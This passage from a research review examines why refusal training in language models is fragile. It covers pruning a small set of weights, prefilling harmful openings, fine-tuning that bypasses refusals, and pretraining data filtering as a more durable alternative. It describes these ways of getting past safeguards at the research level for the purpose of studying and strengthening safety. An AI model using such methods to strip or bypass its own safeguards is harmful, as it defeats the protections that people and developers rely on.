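$$W_{\text{before}}(x_1,x_2) = (x_1,0), \qquad \Delta W(x_1,x_2) = (0,x_2).$$

A safe input $(3,0)$ gives $(3,0)$ before and after training. An unsafe input $(3,2)$ gives $(3,0)$ before training and $(3,2)$ after. The output still contains the 3, and the 2 is a new signal that later layers can turn into a refusal.

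Even a random change to this matrix would point mostly in directions it doesn't use, because the matrix usually has several times as many outputs as inputs. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning, the baseline, changed the matrix less in those directions, which is more informative. The researchers also scaled the change by a factor $\alpha$, giving $W_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Values above 1 made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs, which suggests that the change is fairly self-contained. After training, 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs lay along one direction, compared with 12% for safe inputs. This fits the finding that a single direction can control refusal in many chat models.

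Safe and unsafe inputs also formed separate clusters in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. That result compares base models with their chat releases, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training.

### How few weights refusals depend on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in two Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusals but not for general ability. These weights made up about 3% of the total. (The paper calls them neurons, but each is a single entry in a weight matrix.) Setting them to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse from zero to over 90%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. A parallel analysis divided each weight matrix into independent components,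 called ranks, and found that about 2.5% of them were critical.

Guessing would score about 0.38 on those six tests, so a model at the 0.5 limit has lost over a third of its advantage over guessing. The researchers also counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a failure to refuse. The argument from masking requires that competent harmful answers replaced the refusals, and the 90% figure therefore supports it only in part, because it shows just that the refusals disappeared.

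Pruning doesn't end refusals just by damaging the model. Removing the weights that mattered least for refusals even made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly more resistant to one kind of attack. But the 3% doesn't include all the weights that refusals depend on. Many of those weights also matter for everything else, and the 3% excludes most of these. When the researchers removed the weights most important for refusals without excluding the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. There can also be more than one small set that is enough to change refusals, as the two nearly separate sets of neurons in *Faithfulness to Refusal* showed.

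If fine-tuning undid refusals by disabling these weights, freezing the weights should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues froze increasing shares of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights, starting with those most important for refusals, and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions.

| Share of all weights frozen | Requests not refused, least fine-tuning | Requests not refused, most fine-tuning |
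|---|---|---|
| none | 53% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the model helped against light fine-tuning but hardly at all against heavier fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the safety mechanism. The third claim in the argument is therefore too narrow, because pruning removes something that refusals need, whereas fine-tuning can apparently bypass it without removing it. The new routes may still lead to an old computation that survived safety training, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

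### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Researchers often call safety training "shallow". Qi and colleagues used the word to refer to positions in the response, not layers. They compared chat models with their base models on the text of harmful answers, one token at a time. The two models' probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

Safety training can change a whole response by making a few opening words more likely, because a base model can already continue a refusal. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to between 2.1% and 16.4% of requests, depending on the words, compared with 68.6% without them. The chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests.

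This is similar to bypass, but it happens over the course of a response. The opening words of the response put the model in a state that no longer triggers the weights behind a harmful answer, and different opening words can trigger them again. When the response began with part of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful response in 42% to 57% of cases.

Qi and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning undoes refusals through the same few tokens. They multiplied the training signal from the token at position $t$ by a weight

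$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the chat model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in that model. Once a token is ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 if $\beta_t = 2$ but still 0.89 if $\beta_t = 0.1$. The researchers used larger values of $\beta_t$ for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

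| Harmful responses after fine-tuning on harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| First five tokens protected | 4.6% | 1.9% |

With the same protection, the models learned most harmless tasks about as well as before. So in these experiments, fine-tuning undid refusals largely by changing the opening tokens. The method could help a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without it.

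The opening tokens are only part of the explanation. The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, which lowered the 42–57% reported above to 3–5%. This model held up better when they later fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its refusals, although in several cases less completely.

### Why the opening changes most

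Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the pattern to next-token training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, training raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. For an unexpected "I cannot" with a probability of 0.01, this factor is 0.99. Once the refusal is under way, the next word may have a probability of 0.99, which reduces the factor to 0.01. They prove more generally that if the base model gives each token after some position a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then at the start of training the gradient of the token probabilities at those positions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is an upper bound on how strongly the weights affect the scores.

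Their measurements on two Llama base models fit this only loosely. The probability of the next token did rise sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but only to around 0.5, which the researchers treat as a softer form of their assumption. If the average of $p$ is 0.5, so is the average of $1-p$, so later tokens still get about half the maximum push, and there are many more of them. The theory probably explains some of the concentration on early tokens, but the effect is too small to explain why later ones would hardly change.

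Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a related account in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that early tokens receive training signal from the whole response because they influence every later prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 to 0.5 over the first 20 tokens. They also listed the tokens that the base model favored more than the chat model did, and interpreted them as signs of incomplete safety learning. Most were punctuation and formatting. Because probabilities sum to 1, such tokens exist whenever two models' predictions differ, so their presence alone is little evidence about safety.

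Their intervention lowered the scores of those tokens while the model wrote, which reduced successful continuations of harmful openings from 47.5% to 0.2%. The adjustment exaggerates differences that already exist between the chat model and its base, so the chat model may also lean toward safety at later tokens, but too weakly to change the response. However, the adjustment was drastic, and some continuations may have failed because the text got worse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found a safety signal late in responses. It inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn and found that the hidden state there separated harmful responses from harmless ones, more clearly as the response grew longer. The ordinary tokens of the response carried a much weaker signal.

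How quickly the effect fades also depends on how developers train the model. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), presenting the training material in stages raised the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0. Even standard DPO therefore affected more than the opening of the response. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before it commits to a decision. The changes from training are spread over the assessment, peak near the decision and then fade. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so the reply still depended heavily on the critical tokens, even though they came later in the response.

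### Explanations that need no hidden answer

Refusals could also be easy to undo because safety training changes the weights so little. Yang and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, suspect that this is due to DPO's penalty for departing from the starting model, but neither group tested it. Jain and colleagues' 2023 counting experiments come closer to a test because they varied the size of the updates. Probes failed to recover the old count only when the updates were larger and the model had rarely been trained on the new task. Small updates do seem to preserve old abilities, but this helps explain why masking happens rather than offering an alternative to it.

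In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more independent explanation, which they call elasticity. They treat training as compression and argue that a model best retains what it has seen most of. If the pretraining data is $k$ times as large as the alignment data, their theorem implies that a small amount of further training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Since $k is very large in practice, further training should degrade alignment first. However, the theorem assumes a model trained on all the data together, while developers train on the pretraining data first and the alignment data afterwards.

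In their first experiment, they saved successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later ones to imitate earlier ones and earlier ones to imitate later ones. Training later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096, but the two directions use different target texts, so the losses aren't strictly comparable. In the second experiment, models with more safety training were safer at first but became less safe than the others after a small amount of unsafe training. This result is harder to dismiss, and the masking argument does not predict it. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining, which would also fit masking, since such models have more to uncover.

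The simplest alternative explanation is that large models learn almost anything quickly. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on writing database queries from 14.9 to 99.1, and nobody supposes that safety training had hidden this skill. Six updates are few, but without a comparison case in which the behavior was never taught, we can't tell how much of the speed comes from something hidden.

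### Models that never saw the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such references on a much larger scale than the story experiments. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on all the data and others on data filtered to remove documents about biology with dangerous uses. They then tested the models' knowledge with harmless questions related to the dangerous subjects.

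Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test's four-option questions, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, though their abilities in other subjects hadn't declined.

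For comparison, the researchers took the model trained on the unfiltered data and used circuit-breaking to suppress the same knowledge. This worked about as well as filtering until they trained the models further on text about the dangerous subjects. The filtered models remained resistant through as many as 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

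They also trained the models on unrelated text, which is a better test of masking because such text can't teach the missing facts. Circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights. This is the best support so far for the fourth claim in the argument, since the hidden knowledge came back with far less training than the missing knowledge needed.

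The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers preferred to filter too much rather than too little, and their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models probably also lacked some of the background that makes the tested facts easier to learn, so a model that lacked only those facts might have caught up sooner.

The experiment also tests knowledge, not refusal. None of these models had instruction tuning, so none had learned to refuse in the usual way. The filtered models could still use the dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. Many of the requests that chat models refuse, such as writing an insult or a convincing lie, draw on general skills that no filter could remove without ruining the model. For those requests, it is hard to imagine a useful comparison model that was never taught to do these things.

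### Masking and the cost of reversal in the same model

A direct test of the argument would measure how strongly a model masks its old answers across the layers and how much training it takes to bring them back. The 2023 study by Jain and colleagues measured both for stories with a twist, and included a model that had never been taught them for comparison. Kaleem's study of invented birthplaces measured both for unlearning. Its results are a reason not to expect a simple relationship, since the RMU model quickly recovered the facts even though probes had found no trace of them.

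None of the studies discussed here takes a model trained to refuse and measures both masking across its layers and how easily its safety training can be undone. Leong and colleagues came closest. They traced the harmfulness signal that leads to a refusal through the layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after fine-tuning had undone its refusals, but they didn't trace the answer that a refusal might mask. Zhou and colleagues' lens readings and Wei and colleagues' pruning results come from the same model, but nobody has combined these measurements for individual requests.

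If late suppression makes refusals fragile, then during fine-tuning the model should first resume answering the requests whose answers are most visible at intermediate layers. If the order is unrelated to how visible the answers are at those layers, late suppression would be a poor explanation, though bypass would remain possible.
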